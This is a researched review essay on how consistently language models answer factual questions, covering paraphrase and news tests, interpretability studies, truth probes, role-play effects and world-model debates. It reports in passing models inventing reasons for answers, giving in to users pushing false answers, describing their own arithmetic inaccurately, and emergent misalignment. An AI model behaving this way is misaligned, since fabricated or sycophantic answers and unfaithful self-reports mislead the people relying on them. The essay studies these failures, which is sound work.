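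Ambiguous questions also raise these rates considerably. When the researchers improved their filter for such questions, the rates fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That is more than the entire rate for the best models, so flawed questions could account for much of the remaining inconsistency, but they can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 13%.

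More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024. With the smaller budget it sometimes replied that it lacked the information, but with the larger one it went on to make up reasons for an answer.

### Different questions that need the same fact

Suppose a model has learned that a city is 300 kilometers further north than it is. If all its answers draw on that one stored location, the same error should appear when you ask for the city's latitude, its distance from the North Pole, or whether it is north of another city. Correct answers can't show whether the model uses a single stored location, because separately stored facts would also agree if they were all correct. A shared mistake is better evidence, since separately stored facts are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

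In a 2025 workshop poster, *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein examined GPT-4o's mistakes. The model made the same mistakes regardless of the prompt's exact phrasing or language, but it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They concluded that its answers may not reflect a single world model, meaning one internal representation of how things are that it uses to answer many different questions.

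The result about phrasing can be at least partly reconciled with the paraphrase study, in which GPT-4o's mark changed for 19% of SimpleQA questions. About half of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, and a model that sometimes declines to answer can still make the same mistake whenever it does answer.

Inconsistent answers to different prompts are weaker evidence against a single store of facts than they first appear. Giving a distance takes more calculation than giving a latitude, and the model could start from the same stored location each time but make a new error in the calculation. A researcher could test for this by putting the location in the prompt and checking whether the model then gets the distance right. If it does, but its answers from memory still disagree, separate stores become the more likely explanation.

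### Same-day news and slightly false questions

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on what the search finds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news from February 9 to 22, 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

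In a one-day comparison, removing the five answer options from the same questions lowered accuracy from 86.9% to about 71%. Lucky guesses explain only part of that drop, because a model that knew 71% of the answers and picked at random for the rest would score about 77%. The options must have helped in other ways, perhaps by giving the model something specific to search for or by ruling out near misses.

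Accuracy also varied by language, at 79% for questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 89–91% for the other five services. The study didn't compare translations of the same questions, and part of the Hindi gap came from the mix of topics. In one case, the Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that found an English source answered 10%. Someone who asked such a question in both languages could mistake a difference between sources for a change in what the model knows.

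Suzgun and colleagues also made one detail false in some of the English questions. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the figure in the article, 53%, came from a different organization. The edit changed the correct answer to a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", so it wasn't a paraphrase.

On the unaltered questions, the four chatbots in this test got 88–96% right. On the altered ones they did far worse:

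| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The result for Gemini 3 Pro's final answers comes from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

The scoring probably exaggerates the failure for Claude and Gemini. A chatbot that points out that the organization is wrong and then chooses 53% gets no credit, though in a conversation that could be the most helpful reply. The scoring explains little of GPT-5's failure, because GPT-5 missed the false detail in 64% of cases. The researchers also wrote these errors deliberately, so the rates don't measure how often real users' mistakes mislead a chatbot.

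### Whether unstable answers are a sign of weak knowledge

If answers change mainly on facts a model has barely learned, an unstable answer is a useful sign that the model may be wrong. Faghih and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they separate the questions a model got right in the original wording from the rest. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, 23% of the sets had conflicting answers when the original answer was right, and 54% did when it wasn't. On SimpleQA, the figures were closer, at 34% and 42%.

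GPT-3.5 shows the opposite pattern on SimpleQA, with conflicts in 79% of the sets it originally got right and 46% of the others. This makes sense if instability comes from partial knowledge. GPT-3.5 has learned so few of these facts that it fails on most of them in every wording, and its recall of the few it gets right is often unreliable. The formula for conflicts is consistent with this explanation, since it is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the model is always right or always wrong.

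Repeating a question can also make a model's knowledge of a fact look more reliable than it is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other chatbots agreeing on a wrong name, the model's accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

To find out which facts hold up better, they also asked each model about related facts, about eight for each question. A question about who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, for example, came with others about the same mathematician. They combined the results into one score,

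S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is how often the model gets the original question right and p₁ to pₘ are the same for the m related questions. A model that can answer the original question but few of the related ones gets a low score.

Among questions that each model had answered correctly every time, Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35% by this score. These are the drops in accuracy after they added a single misleading message from another chatbot:

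| Model | Related facts well known | Related facts poorly known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Isolated facts are therefore more fragile, but well-supported ones are fragile too. The difference appeared in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. The score may partly measure how famous a subject is. The study also covers only open models, so the drops could be smaller for leading chatbots.

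Training can make a model's answers about new facts less sensitive to context. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it didn't know, then trained it to give the same answers when other text came before the question. Its accuracy under misleading context was 61%, compared with 31–33% after more ordinary training on the same facts.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) adds a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of reliability. It measured how consistently models applied a concept across related prompts, for 440 model-concept pairs. Among models with similar test scores, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the mistakes would occur. These findings are compatible with the results on related facts, because a model can apply a concept the same way every time and still have it wrong. So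 a user who checks an answer by asking again may learn less than one who asks about something closely related.

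## How a model handles one fact internally

Claude can say that bananas are yellow, and it can confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Claude uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. If so, a model that has learned a fact could still contradict itself when asked about it in these two ways.

Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told the magazine that a model is like a book that names pizza as the best food on page five and pasta on page 17. He thinks it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks, because "It's a book!" The Decoder's short summary of the interview, *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, adds that Claude's two mechanisms "aren't connected to each other".

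Batson is also a co-author of the research behind the banana example, which Anthropic published in July 2025. That research supports a narrower claim.

### Checking the color of a banana

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They told it to answer yes or no and asked, "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". They expected the network to recall the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence of the recall step.

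The answer depended on the network's attention heads. One group, the "concordance heads", carried information from the word "banana" when the color was right, and another, the "discordance heads", did so when the color was wrong.

To find out why, the researchers broke down the activations at each token into features, which are patterns that correspond to a recognizable concept, such as "banana" or "yellow". How strongly a head links the color to the banana depends on a score, which is a sum over pairs of features (plus a bias and an error term):

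score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the color word and uᵢ is its pattern, while bⱼ and vⱼ are the same for feature j at "banana". W is a table of numbers the head learned in training. The combination of banana and yellow raised the score in the concordance heads and lowered it in the discordance heads, and the combination of banana and red did the opposite.

Kamath and colleagues then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, which changed the "Yes" to "No". Like the ablation of Bible-verse neurons in Llama, this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. Changing a "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention. The researchers suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as right, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, you can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working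 out the product.

The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Again, the model showed no clear sign of doing the addition first. The heads responded to a feature for numbers five apart, which fits the 5 in the question but not the 6 in an altered version.

The paper therefore supports the view that models can check an answer differently from how they produce one. But it traces only the yes-or-no question, not the open question "What color is a banana?", so the direct comparison depends on the interview. The paper also doesn't claim that the mechanisms are unconnected. Both groups of heads use the "banana" features, and an open question about bananas would probably activate many of them too. Two procedures can use the same stored fact and still give different answers if one uses it badly.

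*The Validation Gap* (2025) describes four small open models that can do a sum but often fail to notice a wrong result. Some of their attention heads check a sum by comparing the result of the arithmetic with the final answer given in the text. If both are the same wrong number, they match, which is probably why the models miss the error. When the researchers altered a few of these heads, the models caught significantly more of these errors.

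A model's description of how it reached an answer can come from a different process than the answer itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model learned to give such explanations by imitating those in its training text, separately from learning to add.

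### Is a chatbot like a book?

Batson's comparison is apt in one respect, because the training text comes from a huge number of writers who disagree, and pre-training rewards the network for predicting all of them. But a question about the color of a banana has a right answer, unlike the choice between pizza and pasta. If an encyclopedia gave two birth years for the same person, readers would call it a mistake, even though an encyclopedia is also a book.

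A model also differs from a book in that it computes each answer when someone asks, and parts of that computation serve many different questions. A book's text is fixed, and changing a word on page five has no effect on page 17. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas were active. Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". To reach "Austin", the model had combined an intermediate step, Texas, with what it had learned about state capitals.

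They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step route. Two routes to the same answer will usually agree, but they don't have to, so a model could contradict itself this way without having stored two conflicting facts.

Finally, developers train a chatbot, unlike a book, to speak as one character, usually a helpful assistant. That training changes how the network handles facts, including whether it answers "I don't know" when it lacks one.

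### A default "I don't know"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Without the chat format, the model completed the sentence with "pickleball", but in the chat format it generated an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of an athlete with that name.

To trace why a model answers questions about some names but not others, researchers built a substitute for part of its network out of 30 million features, mapped which features influenced which, and tested the map by changing features in the real model. They found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball".

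When the researchers activated the familiar-name features while the model processed the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed features of this kind for the question about Jordan, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical".

This mechanism can fail when a name is only partly familiar. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and they weakened the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson.

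So whether the model answers or declines depends on whether it recognizes the name, not whether it has learned the particular fact. This helps explain why a model can invent details about a well-known person but decline to answer questions about an obscure one. It also complements the argument that training rewards guessing. Post-training had taught this model to decline, but a familiar name could override that training.

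Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples are among the successes. Some tests also failed. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the network's normal activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

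Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that distinguish names a model recognizes from names it doesn't. They found these features in the model before it was trained as a chatbot, yet changing them affected whether the chatbot version refused to answer. Post-training probably reused a distinction the model had already learned from ordinary text.

### Probes for truth

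Recognizing a name is different from representing a statement as true. To look for a signal of truth, researchers use probes, small statistical models that predict something about a text from a network's activations. The test that picked out the larger of two numbers in Llama-3.1-8B was a probe. For truth, researchers run many true and false statements through the network, record the activations x for each, and fit

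P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and statements further along it get a higher probability of being true. A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the ranking is exactly backwards.

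Around 2023, several groups reported that such probes worked on topics they hadn't been trained on. Others then found that probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that this depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, the probe almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers it ranked them well. The early layers probably represent which words belong together before the network accounts for the "not".

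In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. But these probes scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also did badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction.

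A probe trained on all these cases at once did well on every one, so the activations do contain a general signal of truth. But the model may not use it much. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along this general truth direction, the model's answers got slightly worse, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in the right answers.

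### A signal that reverses during a conversation

The signal can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". This let them compare how the model represented the right and wrong answers, regardless of which answer it would have given.

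The researchers first tested the probe on a conversation in which a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the context included two examples of a chatbot giving wrong answers. The probe ranked wrong answers above right ones, so it might have been tracking the answer that fit the context, which is normally also the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to separate right from wrong answers in both cases.

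Next, they placed one of two ready-made conversations in the model's context. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centers in some Indian traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. For each set of questions, they added up the differences between the probe's scores φ for the right and wrong answers:

margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

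The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it fell below zero, which means that the probe now scored the wrong answers higher. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

| Questions | With no earlier conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
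| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Whether a model has experiences is a disputed question, so the chakra result is easier to interpret.

The effect seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the signal switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The signal partly recovered when the researchers added an exchange in which the chatbot criticized its own claims about chakras. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

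The study covers only a few conversations, and its main probes read the activations after the answer, so they can't show that the signal causes the answer. A reversed signal doesn't prove that the truth has disappeared from the network. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe trained only where a model is supposed to be truthful can't distinguish the true answer from the expected one. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training reduces this problem, but other roles may change the expected answer in ways it doesn't cover.

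A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so a fact stored in them should still be available in a new conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this by selecting questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then pressing it for up to four turns to accept a particular false answer. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer on 96% of the questions. When asked again, it was right 8% of the time in the same conversation and 89% of the time in a new one.

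The two follow-up questions were worded differently, which may explain some of that gap. In a smaller test with identical wording, the model gave 16 right answers out of 46 with the full conversation in its context, and 42 out of 46 with only the original question and a neutral reply. A small DeepSeek model gave in almost as often, on 93% of its questions, but then returned to the right answer every time in the same conversation. Giving in once is therefore a poor predictor of a model's next answer. Dutta and colleagues caution that their results describe behavior and don't identify what the network represents internally.

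### One network, many characters

Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit an older idea that one of them, Murray Shanahan, helped develop. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot's replies are best understood as a character's lines. A network trained on text by many kinds of writers can continue a text in the style of any of them. The context rules out some characters but leaves many possible at once.

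Their example is the game of 20 questions. You ask a chatbot to think of an object, ask it questions, then give up and ask what the object was. If you regenerate its last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never chose one at the start. They note that a model could avoid this by recording its choice in hidden notes, as today's reasoning models can.

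Shanahan and colleagues apply the same idea to outdated answers. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France, the 2018 winner, is the current champion. They compare this to a helpful, well-informed person speaking in 2018. The comparison also fits GPT-4.1's answer about Obama quite well. But the explanation is weak unless it predicts which character the model will play, because one could find a character to fit almost any wrong answer.

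Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no true voice behind the characters a model plays, only "role-play all the way down", so it makes little sense to speak literally of a model's beliefs. They wrote mainly about models before post-training, which makes one character much more dominant. Joshi and others gave truth a larger role in 2024, arguing that models learn from their training text to group characters as truthful or untruthful, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026).

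The network shares a great deal between characters, though we would expect it to share little if each had its own separate picture of the world. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features they examined for shared meaning were active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" that they had found in English, the model gave a synonym in each language. But characters can share concepts without sharing beliefs, just as two people who disagree about whether the Earth moves still need the same concept of the Earth.

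Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested beliefs more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras, then used a probe on false claims that the character would have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an invisible ether carries light. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

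After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character as Darwin, the model identified itself as Darwin 98% of the time, but its internal truth signal for false claims he would have believed rose by only 0.05 on the scale. When challenged, the model defended those claims 14% of the time. The role had some effect, since these claims scored higher relative to falsehoods Darwin would have rejected. But the truth signal stayed mostly where it was while the model spoke as Darwin, which is evidence that something factual persists from one character to the next.

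It is harder to reconcile with the chakra conversation, where the signal reversed without any training. The results may differ partly because Sturgeon and colleagues scored separate statements, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the chatbot's "Yes" or "No", which is closer to what the character would say. The two studies also used different models, and a role that develops over several turns may have a stronger effect than a description in a prompt.

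More intensive training did shift the probe's signal in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment. Training the model on a written account of a character's worldview raised the probe's score for the false claims by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible rose by 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may measure how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. But the model also reasoned from false claims more often after this training, which suggests that the training changed more than the model's wording.

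## Whether inconsistent answers show a lack of understanding

Critics often treat a chatbot's contradictory answers as proof that it doesn't understand what it writes about. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who understands a matter has a stable picture of it.
2. A stable picture gives the same answer whenever the same question comes up.
3. Chatbots give different answers to the same question.
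4. Therefore chatbots have no stable picture, and they don't understand.

If the first three statements are true without exception, the fourth follows, but only for matters on which the answers conflict. A chatbot that contradicts itself about the calendar might still understand chemistry. To reach the general conclusion, a critic has to show that the contradictions share a cause that affects everything the model does.

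### Marcus and the missing world model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks chatbots answer inconsistently because pure language models "lack stable, revisable world models", as he wrote after ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro. He had already argued this at length in a June 2025 essay, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, which defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things in the world. An ant, for example, keeps track of its position as it wanders, so it can return straight to its nest.

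Marcus accepts that a world model can be incomplete and contain errors, so his argument doesn't depend on the number of mistakes. It is strongest when missing information can't explain an error. For example, ChatGPT described his friend Harry Shearer, an American actor, as British, although Wikipedia and many other sites give his birthplace as Los Angeles. In Marcus's account, the model stores facts like this in fragments and reassembles them differently depending on small details of the context, so it may call Shearer British one day and American the next. The essay documents the error but doesn't include the repeated runs that would show the answer changing.

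Marcus's chess example is a clearer contradiction. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves after only four and six moves. Marcus argues that a model can get through an opening by imitating recorded games. He says this fails by the middle of a game because there are far too many possible positions and the model keeps no record of the board.

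Marcus also points out that nobody can look inside a language model and find where it stores its facts about a given person. This is weaker evidence, because nobody can find such a place in a human brain either. Researchers have also found some internal structure of the kind he is looking for, such as the features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Behavior is a fairer test of understanding, because an animal or a network can keep track of its surroundings without storing them as a readable list. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 1948 experiment in which rats that had learned a maze took shortcuts they had never walked. A rat that had memorized only a sequence of turns couldn't have done that.

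### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on networks that give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them. Some networks were trained on the shortest routes, others on the shortest routes with random changes to imitate traffic, and others on random walks through the streets. The training data contained only the start, the destination and a list of compass directions for each route, and the networks learned to predict the next turn.

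The networks did well on the usual measures of whether they had learned the city. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But legal turns are weak evidence that a network has a good map. In the researchers' example, players of a game drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

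They therefore used a stricter test. Two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, leave the same legal ways to continue. If q(s) is the situation after a list of directions s, and L(s) is the set of continuations the network accepts, a network with a correct map should satisfy

q(s₁) = q(s₂) ⇒ L(s₁) = L(s₂)

This is a precise version of the requirement that a model give the same answer to the same question, but it compares two routes instead of two wordings. The researchers also tested the networks with detours by giving each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal turn.

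| Training routes | Treated the same situation the same way | Valid trips without detours | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

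Yet the network trained on random walks handled detours well, with 97% of its trips valid even when half of its turns were random. So a network with an inconsistent map can still give reliable directions, at least when its training has covered enough unusual routes.

The strict test also depends on a cutoff, since the researchers counted a turn as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticizes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method that doesn't need them.

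Vafa and colleagues also gave ordinary language models a test similar to the one for the taxi networks, using puzzles about three people in three seats. If the seats are in a row, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" allow exactly the same arrangements. A model that accepts a further statement after one of them should accept it after the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating equivalent descriptions alike. The best score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text puts every model at 0.40 or below. So even on a small, fully specified problem, a model of that generation could give right answers without treating equivalent descriptions consistently.

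Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a single, consistent picture behind a network's predictions of planetary orbits. They trained the network on simulated orbits, which it learned to predict well, and then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The formulas that best fit its force predictions didn't resemble Newton's law of gravity, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

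The astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted orbits decades before Newton's law, so the network might also have had a good picture of orbits that didn't include forces. But if it had learned one alternative law of gravity, the same formula should have appeared in every sample. The researchers conclude that it used separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

### Concepts that models define but misapply

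In Marcus's chess example, ChatGPT stated a rule and then broke it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested for this kind of failure systematically in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then asked the models to recognize examples of the concepts, write new ones, and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognized that its own words didn't rhyme.

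In a separate test, the researchers had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a new query whether the text was an example. If a model has a single idea of the concept, even a wrong one, its answer should match what it was asked to write.

| Model | Misjudged an example | Failed to write one | Failed to edit one | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
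| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The paper doubles the figures for misjudged examples and self-disagreement so that 100% means no better than guessing. The table gives the error rates without this doubling.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, accuses Mancoridis and colleagues of inflating the models' failure rates by doubling them. It then halves the rates for all three tasks, although the paper had doubled only the first. The post's better objection is that the study includes no human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but students often memorize definitions they can't apply. Even so, the poster doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

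The self-disagreement test avoids this objection because it compares each model only with itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with themselves about 30% of the time, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still failed half of the editing tasks. Its errors therefore seem to come more from trouble applying a concept than from conflicting ideas of it, though the tasks differ too much to be sure. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

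### A game board inside the network

The best evidence that a text predictor can have a world model comes from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. It still learned to make legal moves, and the researchers found a representation of the current board in its activations.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this matters with a story about a creature that overhears people playing Othello and starts to call out legal moves. The creature might just have picked up patterns in the sounds, but if you found that it had laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that matched the game, you would conclude that it was keeping track of the board.

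Researchers also altered the board they found in the activations, because finding it there doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that simple changes to this record accurately control its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

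Marcus calls the Othello finding the only solid result of its kind that he has seen. However, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites two studies that argue that models trained on chess games represent the board internally. Those studies looked at specialized chess models, so they don't contradict his claim that ChatGPT loses track of the board.

Even Othello-GPT's model of the board may be less unified than it first seemed, as the same paper cites later work that found it fragmented. Two versions of the network passed the usual tests but got different results on the strict test from the taxi study. The version trained on random synthetic games treated equivalent openings alike and handled unexpected moves. The version trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced such moves.

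Good players avoid most legal positions, so a network trained on championship games gets examples of only a narrow part of what can happen. Chatbots may have the same problem with everyday facts, because people write about interesting trips and famous years but seldom write down that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

### Maps that models build but don't use

A model can also build a correct map and fail to use it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of fruits visited on a random walk through a grid. Each square had its own fruit, so the list showed which fruits were neighbors. They then gave the model pairs such as lime and fig, where the second fruit was two squares to the right of the first, and asked it to make the same move from another fruit.

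Lepori and others had found that both open and commercial models failed at this. Matsutani and colleagues gave the models up to 32 solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places. The examples contained no information about the grid in the question, yet accuracy rose for every model in the main experiment.

The examples made the models rely more on a map they had already built, rather than giving them a better one. Probes recovered which fruits were neighbors no better with the examples than without them. But when the researchers erased the map from the activations, accuracy fell more with the examples present, relative to erasing something unrelated. These were small models that had just read the information, so recalling facts learned in training may work differently.

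Marcus mentions a similar finding in a note to his essay. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt argued that models can encode simple statements faithfully but can't decode them faithfully. Marcus expects encoding to fail too when the statements become more complicated.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

If a model has a stable opinion, you should be able to predict its answer to one question from its answers to others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three areas. The models read about a patient and judged whether to test for kidney disease, read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf, and predicted the results of social science experiments.

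Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds(yes) = α + β × log-odds(z)

where α and β depend on the prompt but not on the case. If a model's answers had little to do with one another, no value of z would predict them well.

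For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weak models. The weak models also changed their decisions when the same choice was presented in a different form. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), or one third when r = 2. Weaker models often required better odds when the prompt called the decision a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

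Chatbots vary in how often they give different answers to the same question, and better models do so less often. However, the study's prompts contained everything the models needed to know about each case. Its results are therefore better evidence of whether a model consistently draws the same conclusion from the information it is given than of whether it recalls a fact reliably.

A model's belief could also vary from run to run. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the models' stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they had followed. A model can be consistent within one conversation and reach a different opinion in the next.

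### Moses and Nassau Street

People also give answers that conflict with what they know. Psychologists have studied the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" since 1981. Many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. We wouldn't conclude that they lack a stable picture of the story, so having one doesn't guarantee the right answer every time. More than a quarter of the people in the car wash survey also chose to walk.

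A skeptic can reply that the same slip may mean different things in a person and a machine, and Mancoridis and colleagues give the best version of this argument. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a short exam can rule most of them out. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand in ways that people never do, we can't assume that a model that gives a right answer but also makes an odd slip understands the concept as well as a person who does the same.

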